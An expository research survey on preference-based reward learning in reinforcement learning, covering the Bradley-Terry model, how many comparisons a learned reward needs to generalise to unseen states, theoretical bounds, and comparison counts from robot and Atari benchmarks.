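# How many comparisons a preference-learned reward needs to generalise to unseen states

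## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a cup, and takes an action, such as applying a torque at each motor. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these numbers over time. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, but for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg it is hard to express the goal in terms of sensor readings. An agent trained on a rough attempt can score well without doing what its designers wanted.

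Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to judgements instead of using a hand-written one. A person, or a program standing in for a person, looks at two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. A segment is a run of consecutive states and actions, often one or two seconds long. A pair of segments and the answer together make one comparison, or query. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues extended the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare segments consistently than to score them consistently.

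The drawback is that a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Few projects have the resources to ask a person thousands of such questions. So it matters how many comparisons a learned reward needs, especially to give sensible values in states that appeared in none of the compared segments.

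### From answers to a reward function

Fitting a reward to answers requires some assumption about how the two are linked. Nearly all work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to infer the strength of competitors from the results of paired contests. Write R(A) for the total reward of segment A, that is, the sum of the rewards of its steps. The model gives the probability that the person prefers A to B as

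P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

If one segment has a total reward of 3 and another has a total of 2, the person picks the better one with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)), which is about 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Many versions multiply the totals by a constant β, which represents how reliable the person is. With β = 0 the person picks at random, with β = 5 the probability for the same pair rises to 0.993, and as β grows further the error rate approaches zero.

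The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and outputs a number. The training program adds up these numbers over each segment to get its total, then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, if the person picks the segment with total 3, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks the other, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment moves the two totals closer together and may reverse their order. A verdict of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each segment. The procedure is ordinary binary classification, except that the useful product is the learned reward rather than the classification.

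People sometimes press the wrong button, even on easy pairs. Under the plain formula, one such mistake on a pair whose totals differ by 10 produces a loss of 10 and can distort the whole fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and caps the loss from a mistake at about 3.

Most methods still assume that people judge a segment by its summed reward, but this is open to doubt. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash; in the other, it escapes the wall with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first clip because the crash lies outside it, but most viewers would surely choose the second. They propose that people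 instead judge by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. In a grid-world delivery task, regret predicted human answers better than summed reward did. In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when people judge by regret but the software assumes summed reward. The fitted function then approximates the advantage of each action over the best alternative, and using it as a reward does little harm if one pitfall is dealt with.

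### What the answers leave open

Some properties of the reward cannot be learned from any number of comparisons. The simplest example is a constant added to the reward of every step. If two segments each last 25 steps, adding 4 per step raises both totals by 100 and leaves the difference between them unchanged. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because every behaviour gains equally, but it can change the best policy when episodes can end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, yet comparisons between segments of equal length cannot distinguish the two rewards. Researchers commonly avoid the problem by making all episodes the same length, and many also rescale the learned reward to have an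 average of zero.

The scale of a reward can be learned from comparisons only if the answers contain noise. Suppose the true totals for two segments are 3 and 2, and the reward model doubles them to 6 and 4. It then predicts that people choose the better segment 88% of the time instead of 73%, an error that would show up if people were asked about the same pair often enough. Without noise, the better segment wins every time under both rewards, so the answers can't distinguish them. Noise-free answers also lose the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, which can determine the best action. In an example from Knox and colleagues, the choice is between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, but if the prize is 9, it loses half a point on average. A person who always answers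 correctly ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so no number of these answers would be enough to learn whether to gamble.

With unlimited data, noisy answers are more informative about the reward than perfect ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this, and shows that unlimited Bradley-Terry answers about every possible stretch of behaviour, whatever its length, would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The paper notes that this result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on seeing each pair many times. With a few hundred questions, most of them about different pairs, neither condition is close to holding.

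When the number of questions is limited, the bigger difficulty is probably dividing credit among the steps of a segment. An answer depends only on each segment's total reward. A total of 3 over five steps might mean 0.6 at every step, 3 when a gripper closes and nothing otherwise, or a large gain followed by a loss. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, stress that all these divisions fit the same answer equally well, yet policy training uses the rewards for individual steps, which the data did not constrain. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, blame the neglect of this credit assignment problem for both the large amount of data needed and the poor quality of many learned rewards.

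Using single-step segments would remove the ambiguity about which step deserves credit, but it would require more comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on simulated robots, they judged that matching their earlier results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. In practice, two things determine how credit is divided among the states in a segment. The same state appears in several segments alongside different states, and a neural network tends to give similar states similar rewards. Only the second applies to a state that appeared in no comparison.

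### The training loop and the source of the answers

Most systems gather comparisons while the agent is learning. The agent acts with its current policy, which is random at first, and the system stores its behaviour. The system then draws pairs of segments from this store, asks a teacher (a person or program) to compare them, and refits the reward model to all the answers so far. Reinforcement learning improves the policy using the updated reward model. The cycle repeats with behaviour from the improved policy until the query budget, the total number of comparisons allowed, runs out.

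This design creates two practical problems. An agent acting at random mostly twitches, and a teacher can say little about which of two twitches is better. The learned reward also keeps changing, so stored experience carries out-of-date rewards. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addresses the first problem by letting the agent explore on its own before the teacher compares any behaviour, and the second by recomputing the rewards of all stored experience after each refit.

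Other systems learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Zhou and Biyik's method chooses which comparisons to ask for from all possible pairs of recordings; a thousand recordings make 499,500 pairs. A fixed set is useful where running a half-trained agent would be slow or dangerous. However, the policy may later reach states that the recordings lack, and no new comparisons will be collected to correct the reward there. Christiano and colleagues tested gathering all their comparisons for the video game Pong at the beginning of training. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

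In most published experiments, the teacher is a script that adds up the true reward of each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. The experimenter knows the true reward, but the learner never sees it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for using a script. It answers instantly, and the experimenter can use the true reward to score the final behaviour. Because a flawless teacher is unrealistic, the benchmark also includes scripted teachers with defects. One answers more randomly the closer the two totals are, another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a third gives more weight to the end of a segment than to its beginning. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is good, or declare a tie when the two segments are nearly equal.

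These defects are guesses about people and may be inaccurate. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared the answers of scripted and human teachers and reported that, on some easy tasks, existing methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones.

 A count obtained from a flawless script is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate for people.

### Four tests of a learned reward

The easiest way to check a learned reward is to test it on held-out comparisons. Researchers set some comparisons aside, fit the reward model to the rest, and measure how often it predicts the answers they set aside. They don't need to know the true reward, so the test works with human teachers. But the held-out comparisons come from the same data as the others, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the reward is right in states missing from that data.

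Benchmarks more often use the true reward to score the policy that was trained while the reward was being learned. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues divide that score by the score the same kind of agent earns when it trains on the true, hand-written reward, so a result of 1 means the agent trained from comparisons did equally well.

In a retraining test, which is stricter, the experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by the true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argues that a method that passes only the alongside test has learned a policy, with the reward as a training aid, and should not be described as having learned a reward. The paper's toy example has two rooms and rewards the agent for staying in the inner one. The original policy settles there, so few comparisons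 cover the outer room, and the reward network may assign mistakenly high values to parts of it. The original policy can still behave well, but a new one may go straight to those parts of the outer room.

A transfer test measures whether the learned reward works in a different environment or task setting from the one that supplied the comparisons. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) includes such a test, scoring rewards for grid-world and street-map navigation in both the training environments and new ones. Skalse and colleagues observe that no guarantee is possible if the new environment leads the agent to very different states, and that the learned reward's values in those states depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

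A learned reward can pass the held-out test and fail the retraining test. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a feeding robot; the numbers here are simplified. Let d be the distance in centimetres from the patient's mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is −|d|, which is highest when the spoon is at the mouth. In almost all the recorded behaviour the spoon approaches from the front, where d is positive and −|d| equals −d. A reward model that has learned −d predicts every held-out answer from such recordings as well as the true reward would. But the learned reward is 0 at the mouth and +20 at 20 centimetres behind it, where the true reward is −20. A new policy trained on the learned reward therefore carries the spoon past the patient's face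 towards the back of the head.

The number of comparisons this reward needs depends on which test it has to pass and on where the segments came from. A modest number of frontal pairs is enough for the held-out test. For the retraining test, a million more frontal pairs would not help, because −d and −|d| rank every one of them the same way, but one pair comparing a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head would distinguish the two. The number can even be zero, since Shin (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on many standard collections of recorded behaviour, a trivial reward function learned from no comparisons already yields a good policy.

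## The number of comparisons that theory requires

The most demanding goal is a reward that is right for every action in every state, including states that no sensible policy would visit. Such a reward would pass the retraining test, as well as a transfer test in any environment with the same states and actions. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) work out how many comparisons this goal takes. They call the goal compatible reward identification, because the learned reward has to be compatible with the person's preferences for every possible pair of trajectories, where a trajectory is the full run of states and actions in one episode.

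### Filling in a table of rewards

The environment has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The reward is a table with a separate number for each combination of state, action and step. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 1, the table has 40 entries. If we assume for now that the person always picks the better option, learning from their answers amounts to sorting the 40 entries from worst to best.

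If the learner has to submit all its questions before seeing any answers, it must ask about every pair, which takes HSA(SA − 1)/2 questions in general and 780 here. It can't safely skip even one pair, because the two entries might be neighbours in the final order. Every other entry would then beat both of them or lose to both, so the other 779 answers would be the same whichever of the two was better.

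A learner that sees each answer before choosing the next question needs far fewer comparisons. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, it doesn't need to compare X with Z. The minimum is then of the order of HSA log₂(SA), the known number of comparisons needed for sorting. For a small table, counting the possible orders gives a more precise minimum. Forty entries have 40! possible orders, and in the worst case an answer eliminates no more than half of those still possible, so sorting takes at least log₂(40!), or about 160, comparisons. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, never needs more than 177.

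The number of comparisons falls again if each answer gives the probability of a choice instead of the choice itself. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.73 means a difference of about 1 in total reward. Thirty-nine such differences are enough to link all 40 entries, and the general formula is H(SA − 1). The reward at each step is then known except for an added constant. People can't state their own choice probabilities exactly, as Drago and colleagues acknowledge, but a learner can estimate them by repeating questions.

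| Type of answer | 40 entries | 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct, all questions fixed in advance | 780 | 49,995,000 |
| Always correct, questions chosen one at a time | about 160 | about 118,000 |
| Exact choice probabilities | 39 | 9,999 |

Each of these minimums grows in proportion to the episode length, H. They grow only linearly because the person judges a trajectory by adding up the rewards of its steps. If people judged trajectories in a way that no sum of step rewards could reproduce, every trajectory would have to appear in at least one question. For the 40-entry example with five steps, that means 40⁵, or about 102 million, trajectories.

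Drago and colleagues prove that, with noiseless answers, leaving out a single necessary comparison can produce the largest error possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner never finds out which of the two best entries, X or Y, is better. All the other answers fit a reward that puts either X or Y near 1 and everything else near 0. A learner that picks the wrong one misjudges both X and Y by almost the full range. In practice the mistake would often be harmless. If the 40 rewards were evenly spaced, for example, swapping two neighbours would shift each of them by only 0.026. But noiseless answers don't reveal how far apart the rewards are, so the learner can't tell whether its mistake is large or small.

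For the same reason, even a perfectly sorted table may not be enough to act well, as the gamble described by Knox and colleagues illustrates. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), noiseless answers can leave the best policy undetermined (*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, 2023). A reward can therefore agree with every noiseless preference and still fail the retraining test.

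Two assumptions separate these counts from most work in robotics. The first is that the table is finite, whereas joint angles and positions vary continuously. The second is that the learner can construct any trajectory, for instance by replacing one state and action in the middle of a recording. A physical robot can't jump between unrelated states, and Drago and colleagues name this as a limitation, since their counts leave out the effort of reaching the states. Wang and colleagues allow only trajectories that the agent has produced, because people may struggle to judge artificial ones.

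### Noisy answers and near-ties

Real people make mistakes, so a learner has to repeat its questions. Drago and colleagues' method first searches for a good chain of questions, in which the person compares each entry with the next one in the order. It then asks each question in the chain many times, turns the share of answers into a probability, and turns the probability into a difference in reward. To get the whole table right to within an error of ε, except with a small probability δ, the method needs at most on the order of

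S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

answers, leaving aside further logarithmic factors and assuming that the rewards don't span a very wide range. To find V, calculate p(1 − p) for every question in the chain, where p is the probability of choosing the first option, and take the lowest value. V can't exceed 1/4, which it reaches when every pair in the chain is equally good.

The fourth power arises because errors add up along the chain. To keep the accumulated error below ε, the learner must estimate each difference to within about ε/(SA)^1.5. That takes about (SA)³/ε² repetitions of each question, and there are about SA questions. For the 40-entry table with ε = 0.1 and V = 1/4, the formula gives about 4 billion answers before constants and logarithms.

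This upper bound is very loose because the proof allows for all the errors adding up in the worst direction, while independent errors partly cancel out. Ordinary statistics gives a more useful estimate. If neighbouring entries are nearly equal, 400 answers give the difference between them with a standard error of 0.1, so measuring all 39 differences in the chain takes 39 × 400 = 15,600 answers. The standard error of the difference between the top and bottom entries is then about 0.6, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 600,000 answers. Drago and colleagues don't prove a minimum for noisy answers, so the true requirement could be lower.

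Their simulations also suggest that the formula overestimates how many comparisons are needed. In random environments with nine table entries per step and rewards between 0 and 1, they ran a retraining test, computing the best policy for the final learned reward and scoring it by the true reward. Even when the method was set to tolerate an error of 7.5, the policies earned 3.572 on average, against a best possible 3.576.

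The choice of questions matters because V is squared in the formula. Drago and colleagues conclude that the most useful questions are near-ties, where the person would choose each option about half the time. The table below shows why, using the standard error of an estimated log-odds.

| True difference in total reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Answers needed to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.1 |
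|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | about 510 |
| 2 | 88% | about 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 2.2 million |

When one option wins almost every time, the learner has to wait for its rare losses to find out how large the difference is. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because clear preferences would seem more informative, and they suspect a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. This seems reasonable, since the advantage of near-ties depends on people making errors at exactly the rates the model predicts. Someone who finds two clips equally good may just pick the one on the left.

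Near-ties are also the least informative about which option is better. With a difference of 0.1, the better option wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,100 answers to identify it with 95% confidence. With a difference of 2, a single answer is right 88% of the time. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) scores a reward by the share of test pairs it ranks correctly, in effect a held-out test. It cites a result by Pukdee and colleagues that the number of answers needed to rank pairs correctly depends on the margin between the options and on how well the comparisons connect them. So a reward can rank most clear-cut held-out pairs correctly long before it gets the sizes of the differences right.

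### How structure extends a reward to unseen states

If a table stores a separate reward for each state, the reward of a state that appears in no comparison stays unknown, however many questions the person answers about other states. Tables also become impractically large. Dividing each of a robot arm's seven joint angles into ten intervals gives 10 million states, without counting the positions of objects on the bench. To generalise to unseen states, the learner has to assume something about how the rewards of different states are related.

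The simplest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a car these might be its speed, its distance from the centre of the lane and its distance from the nearest other car. The learner then has to find d weights instead of SA table entries, and can use them to calculate the reward of any state, including states that appeared in no comparison.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in the best case, comparisons among d + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover the weights exactly, where d is the number of features. With five features, that means six trajectories linked by five comparisons. Each answer gives one equation relating the unknown weights to the difference between two trajectories' feature totals, and five independent equations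 determine the five weights.

The result requires graded answers that give the exact Bradley-Terry probability, so it is the linear counterpart of the 39 comparisons in the table example. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating these answers by asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale, although ratings lose some of the consistency that makes comparisons attractive. They also expect practical datasets to need significantly more comparisons, because practitioners generally don't know whether the reward is linear or which set of trajectories is best.

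For ordinary answers, where the person simply picks one option, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound on the error in the weights after n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small correction term, the error is at most

C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where C is a constant and γ is a lower limit on the slope of the curve that converts differences in reward into choice probabilities. If everything else stays fixed, the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n). Twice as many features take twice as many answers for the same accuracy.

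Halving the error requires four times as many comparisons, because the learner is estimating probabilities from random choices. Suppose a person prefers one clip to another 73% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the observed share typically differs from the true value by 4.4 percentage points. After 400 it differs by 2.2 points, and after 10,000 by 0.44. The first few hundred comparisons therefore bring most of the improvement, and reducing the error tenfold requires a hundred times as many.

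The bound measures error only along the directions in which the compared options differed. For the feeding robot from the previous section, the reward is w₁x + w₂|x|, where x is the spoon's signed distance from the mouth. In front of the face, x and |x| are equal, so every comparison there depends only on w₁ + w₂, which is −1 for both the true weights (0 and −1) and the mistaken ones (−1 and 0). A comparison between a spoon at the mouth and one behind it depends instead on w₁ − w₂, which is 1 for the true weights and −1 for the mistaken ones.

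In their guarantee for the resulting policy, Zhu and colleagues multiply the error in the reward weights by a factor that grows when the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's behaviour poorly. If some feature of that behaviour never varied in the comparisons, the guarantee can become useless however many comparisons there are. A linear reward therefore doesn't require a comparison in every state, but the comparisons must vary every relevant combination of features. The features must also be known beforehand, and learning them from data is a separate problem.

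Even when the data cover the best policy well, the usual fitting method can lead to a poor one. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the data contain. Actions that appear rarely in the data cause this failure, because their estimated rewards may be much too high by chance and the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate.

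The paper's solution, a form of pessimism, is to keep every set of weights that fits the answers reasonably well and score each policy by the least favourable set. The shortfall in the four-action problem then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A matching lower bound shows that in the worst case no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor. Pessimism produces a good policy by steering it away from states missing from the data, but it doesn't make the reward any more accurate in those states.

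### Finding a good policy needs fewer answers

In the earlier table with ten states and four actions, a learner might only need to choose the best action in each state. Finding the best of four actions takes three noiseless comparisons, so 30 are enough for all ten states, whereas sorting the whole table takes at least 160. But none of the 30 comparisons is between different states. If the agent later moves to an environment where its actions determine the next state, the learned reward can't be used to choose which state to go to.

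This reduction in comparisons is typical, because a policy needs an accurate reward only in the states it might reach. Wang and colleagues use this by placing an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person. Whenever the algorithm requests the reward of some behaviour, the interface checks a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. If their values are all close, it returns a number without asking the person. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare the behaviour with a fixed reference several times, works out the reward from the answers and discards the functions that no longer fit.

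The agent may have to practise for a very large number of episodes, but the number of questions depends only on how hard the reward is to learn and on the accuracy that the algorithm requires. When people compare single actions in a table, the method finds a policy within ε of the best using at most on the order of

H²S²A² / (α²ε²)

comparisons, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Here α is the lowest slope of the choice curve over the range of possible differences, so it plays the same role as γ in the linear bound. For the 40-entry table, the part of the formula that depends on the size of the table is 40² = 1,600. The corresponding part of Drago and colleagues' bound is 40⁴, or 2.56 million. Both formulas are upper limits, and ε means something different in each: the shortfall of a policy in one, and the error in a table of rewards in the other. The ratio is therefore only a rough guide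 to how much easier the policy goal is.

Learning the complete reward before training a policy has another drawback. Unless good recordings already exist, somebody has to collect behaviour from all over the environment, and Wang and colleagues point out that this exploration is at least as hard as reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues (2023) study the case where recordings exist and, like Zhu and colleagues, assume that the recordings have good coverage.

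Wang and colleagues prove that asking people to rank K options at once can divide the number of questions by about K when K is small. But their proof places many copies of the same two options in one ranking and treats the results as independent, and they doubt that a real person would judge the copies independently. Zhu and colleagues analyse only short rankings because people have trouble comparing more than a few items, and they cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

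Other results measure regret, which is the total reward lost over all episodes because the agent didn't yet know the best policy. In 2026 Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, proved that regret need grow only as √T over T episodes for a broad class of reward functions. (PbRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning.) If rewards and the environment's behaviour are both linear in d features, their bound is of the order of

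dH√T · max(H^1.5, 1/κ)

where κ is a constant that depends on the problem. The average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it again takes four times as many episodes. Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons isn't fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. The conclusion concerns the rate of improvement. The bound still exceeds the one for numerical rewards by factors that involve H and κ, and these factors can be large.

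Weaker assumptions can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) replaces linear functions with a broad family of smooth ones. In each round the agent runs two policies from the same starting state, and a person picks the better trajectory. The bound on total regret after K rounds grows as K to the power 1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1)), where b is larger for smoother functions and smaller when states and actions have more dimensions. With b = 3, the bound grows as K^(5/6), so halving the bound on average regret takes 64 times as many comparisons. For extremely smooth functions, halving it takes close to four times as many.

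All of these regret bounds are guarantees on the alongside test. They limit the reward lost by policies that the agent ran while it was learning, but not the error of the learned reward in states that those policies did not visit. Drago and colleagues accept that identifying the full reward takes more comparisons because they want a reward that remains useful to a different agent or in a slightly different environment.

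### The cost of near-certain answers

The constants α and γ in these formulas shrink exponentially as the range of rewards widens. If people compare whole trajectories of ten steps, with rewards of up to 1 per step, two totals can differ by 10. The slope of the choice curve at that difference, α, is about 1/22,000, so the factor 1/α² in Wang and colleagues' general bound is about 485 million.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a weakness of existing algorithms and not only of the mathematics. The paper studies language models, where a person compares two responses to the same prompt. If one response is worth 10 and another 8, and the learner compares each with a poor response worth 0, the poor response beats the first about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000. Telling the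 two good responses apart this way takes many thousands of comparisons. When they are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time.

Their algorithm therefore raises the standard of comparison as it learns. At first it compares the model's new responses with those of the original model. After a fixed number of comparisons it replaces the original with the improved model, and then it repeats the process. Each stage improves the reward by at least a constant amount, so the number of stages has to grow only in proportion to the reward range, R. The total number of comparisons is at most on the order of

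d R⁷ log(N/δ) / ε²

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The main proof assumes that the probability of each choice is a linear function of d features of the pair.

Earlier work had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable, but this result shows that it can be avoided. The improvement appears only for wide reward ranges, though. At R = 10, R^7 is 10 million, whereas exp(R) is about 22,000. If the older bounds grow as exp(R) and the other factors are equal, the new bound is lower only when R exceeds about 21.

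A small experiment supports the reasoning behind the algorithm. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a language model, one on comparisons between pairs of its own current responses and the other on comparisons between its current responses and the original model's. After two rounds, both versions beat the original about 87% of the time, but the average reward was −3.35 for the first and −4.09 for the second.

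The chain of near-ties in Drago and colleagues' method avoids large differences in a similar way. If 40 entries are evenly spaced between 0 and 10, neighbours differ by only 0.26, and the answer to every question in the chain is close to a coin flip. Neither approach helps when nothing lies between the extremes. For example, a robot's ordinary outcomes might be worth between 0 and 1 and a crash −20. A person would prefer the crash to an outcome worth 0 about once in 500 million comparisons, and even less often if the crash were worth −30. No one could realistically collect enough answers to tell the two values apart. Yet a shortcut that gains 0.5 and causes a crash one time in 50 is worth taking if a crash is worth −20 but not if it is worth −30.

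## The number of comparisons used in control benchmarks

Agents have learned to control simulated robots from a few hundred comparisons, while the theoretical bounds run to billions of answers even for a table of 40 rewards. The gap is partly because the bounds have to hold in the worst case. Most experiments also have an easier goal because they use the alongside test, in which the reward only has to be good enough, in the states that one agent visits, to keep that agent improving.

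### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. On most tasks, contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared 700 pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. One of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the tasks. In other runs, a scripted teacher answered 350, 700 or 1,400 queries per task.

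With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across all eight tasks, and with 1,400 scripted answers they did slightly better than those agents. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. If so, the agents did well partly because the learned reward differed from the true one, so a high score on the alongside test is poor evidence that a reward is accurate.

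The true rewards in these tasks are also simple. Most are linear functions of distances, positions and velocities, and the rest are quadratic. If a reward depends on ten such quantities, 700 answers amount to 70 per weight, although the network also has to learn the form of the function.

Except on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, human answers were more efficient, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. These ratios are rough because each human result comes from one run, while each scripted result is an average of five.

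Seven Atari games needed more comparisons, and people answered 5,500 queries per game. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted answers were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on scripted answers improved substantially but never matched training on the true reward. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as or slightly worse than agents given the same number of scripted answers, and often matched those given 40% fewer. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the true reward. People favoured any progress towards overtaking a car, whereas an agent that relies on the game's score has to overtake one by chance before it learns anything.

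Christiano and colleagues then provided comparisons themselves to teach behaviours that had no ready-made reward. They trained the hopping robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. Because there was no true reward to score these agents by, the evidence consists of videos.

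"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tests the method with parts removed one at a time, using 700 scripted answers per robot task and 5,500 per game. Very short clips need more comparisons and don't save much of the teacher's time, because people took about as long to judge them as clips of one or two seconds. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training led some Pong agents to play endless rallies.

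More surprisingly, replacing the comparisons with the true total reward of each segment worked much worse on the robot tasks, even though a total contains far more information than a one-bit answer. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes the totals hard for a network to fit.

### PEBBLE

The 2017 system trained its agents on-policy, meaning that an agent learned from its latest behaviour and then discarded that data. This works well when the reward is changing, but the agent needs a lot of experience. PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, makes better use of both the experience and the answers.

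The agent first explores for 10,000 time steps without any task reward. Its reward in each state is instead the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest state in its memory, so unfamiliar states give more reward than familiar ones. By the time the teacher sees any clips, the agent has moved in many different ways.

The teacher then starts to answer queries in sessions, which take place every 20,000 steps in the locomotion tasks, or roughly every 20 episodes. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons, the teacher compares 140 pairs per session for a two-legged walker and 70 for a four-legged one. After each session, the program refits three small neural networks to all the answers so far.

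Between sessions the agent trains off-policy, learning from everything in its memory, including the behaviour of much earlier policies. Recalculating the stored rewards keeps them consistent with the current reward model. If the first reward model gave a clumsy lunge 0.8 and the current one gives it 0.1, then without the recalculation the agent would go on learning that lunging is worth 0.8.

Lee and colleagues tested budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 scripted answers on three locomotion tasks. With 1,400 answers, the agents performed as well as agents trained with the same learning algorithm on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method didn't match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers.

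On the four-legged walker with 1,400 answers, recalculating the stored rewards greatly improved performance, and initial exploration sped up learning and raised the final score. Segments of several steps again worked better than single steps. Asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain helped on this robot but not on the two simpler ones.

The numbers were much smaller when humans gave the answers. Lee and colleagues, again acting as teachers themselves, trained a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. The backflip had taken 900 comparisons in 2017, though in both cases the researchers judged the result by watching it. A benchmark's "true" reward is sometimes a poor description of what people want. One walking robot earned the maximum score from the benchmark's hand-written reward while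 using only one leg, and Lee and colleagues corrected this with another 200 answers.

Robot-arm tasks needed far more comparisons. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues used budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 scripted answers for four tasks, such as opening a window, and 25,000 or 50,000 for two others. A person taking four seconds per answer would need about 56 hours to make 50,000 comparisons. A later method, SURF, needed fewer because it also learned from unlabelled segments.

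### What wrong answers cost

The scripted teachers in those experiments never made mistakes. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues added the defects described earlier one at a time. The noisy teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, and the short-sighted one gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the first step of a 50-step segment has 0.6% of the weight of the last.

The teachers that skip pairs or declare ties use a threshold equal to a tenth of the current policy's average total reward per segment, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. If that average is 25, one teacher declares a tie when the two segments' totals differ by less than 2.5, and the other skips a pair when both totals are below 2.5.

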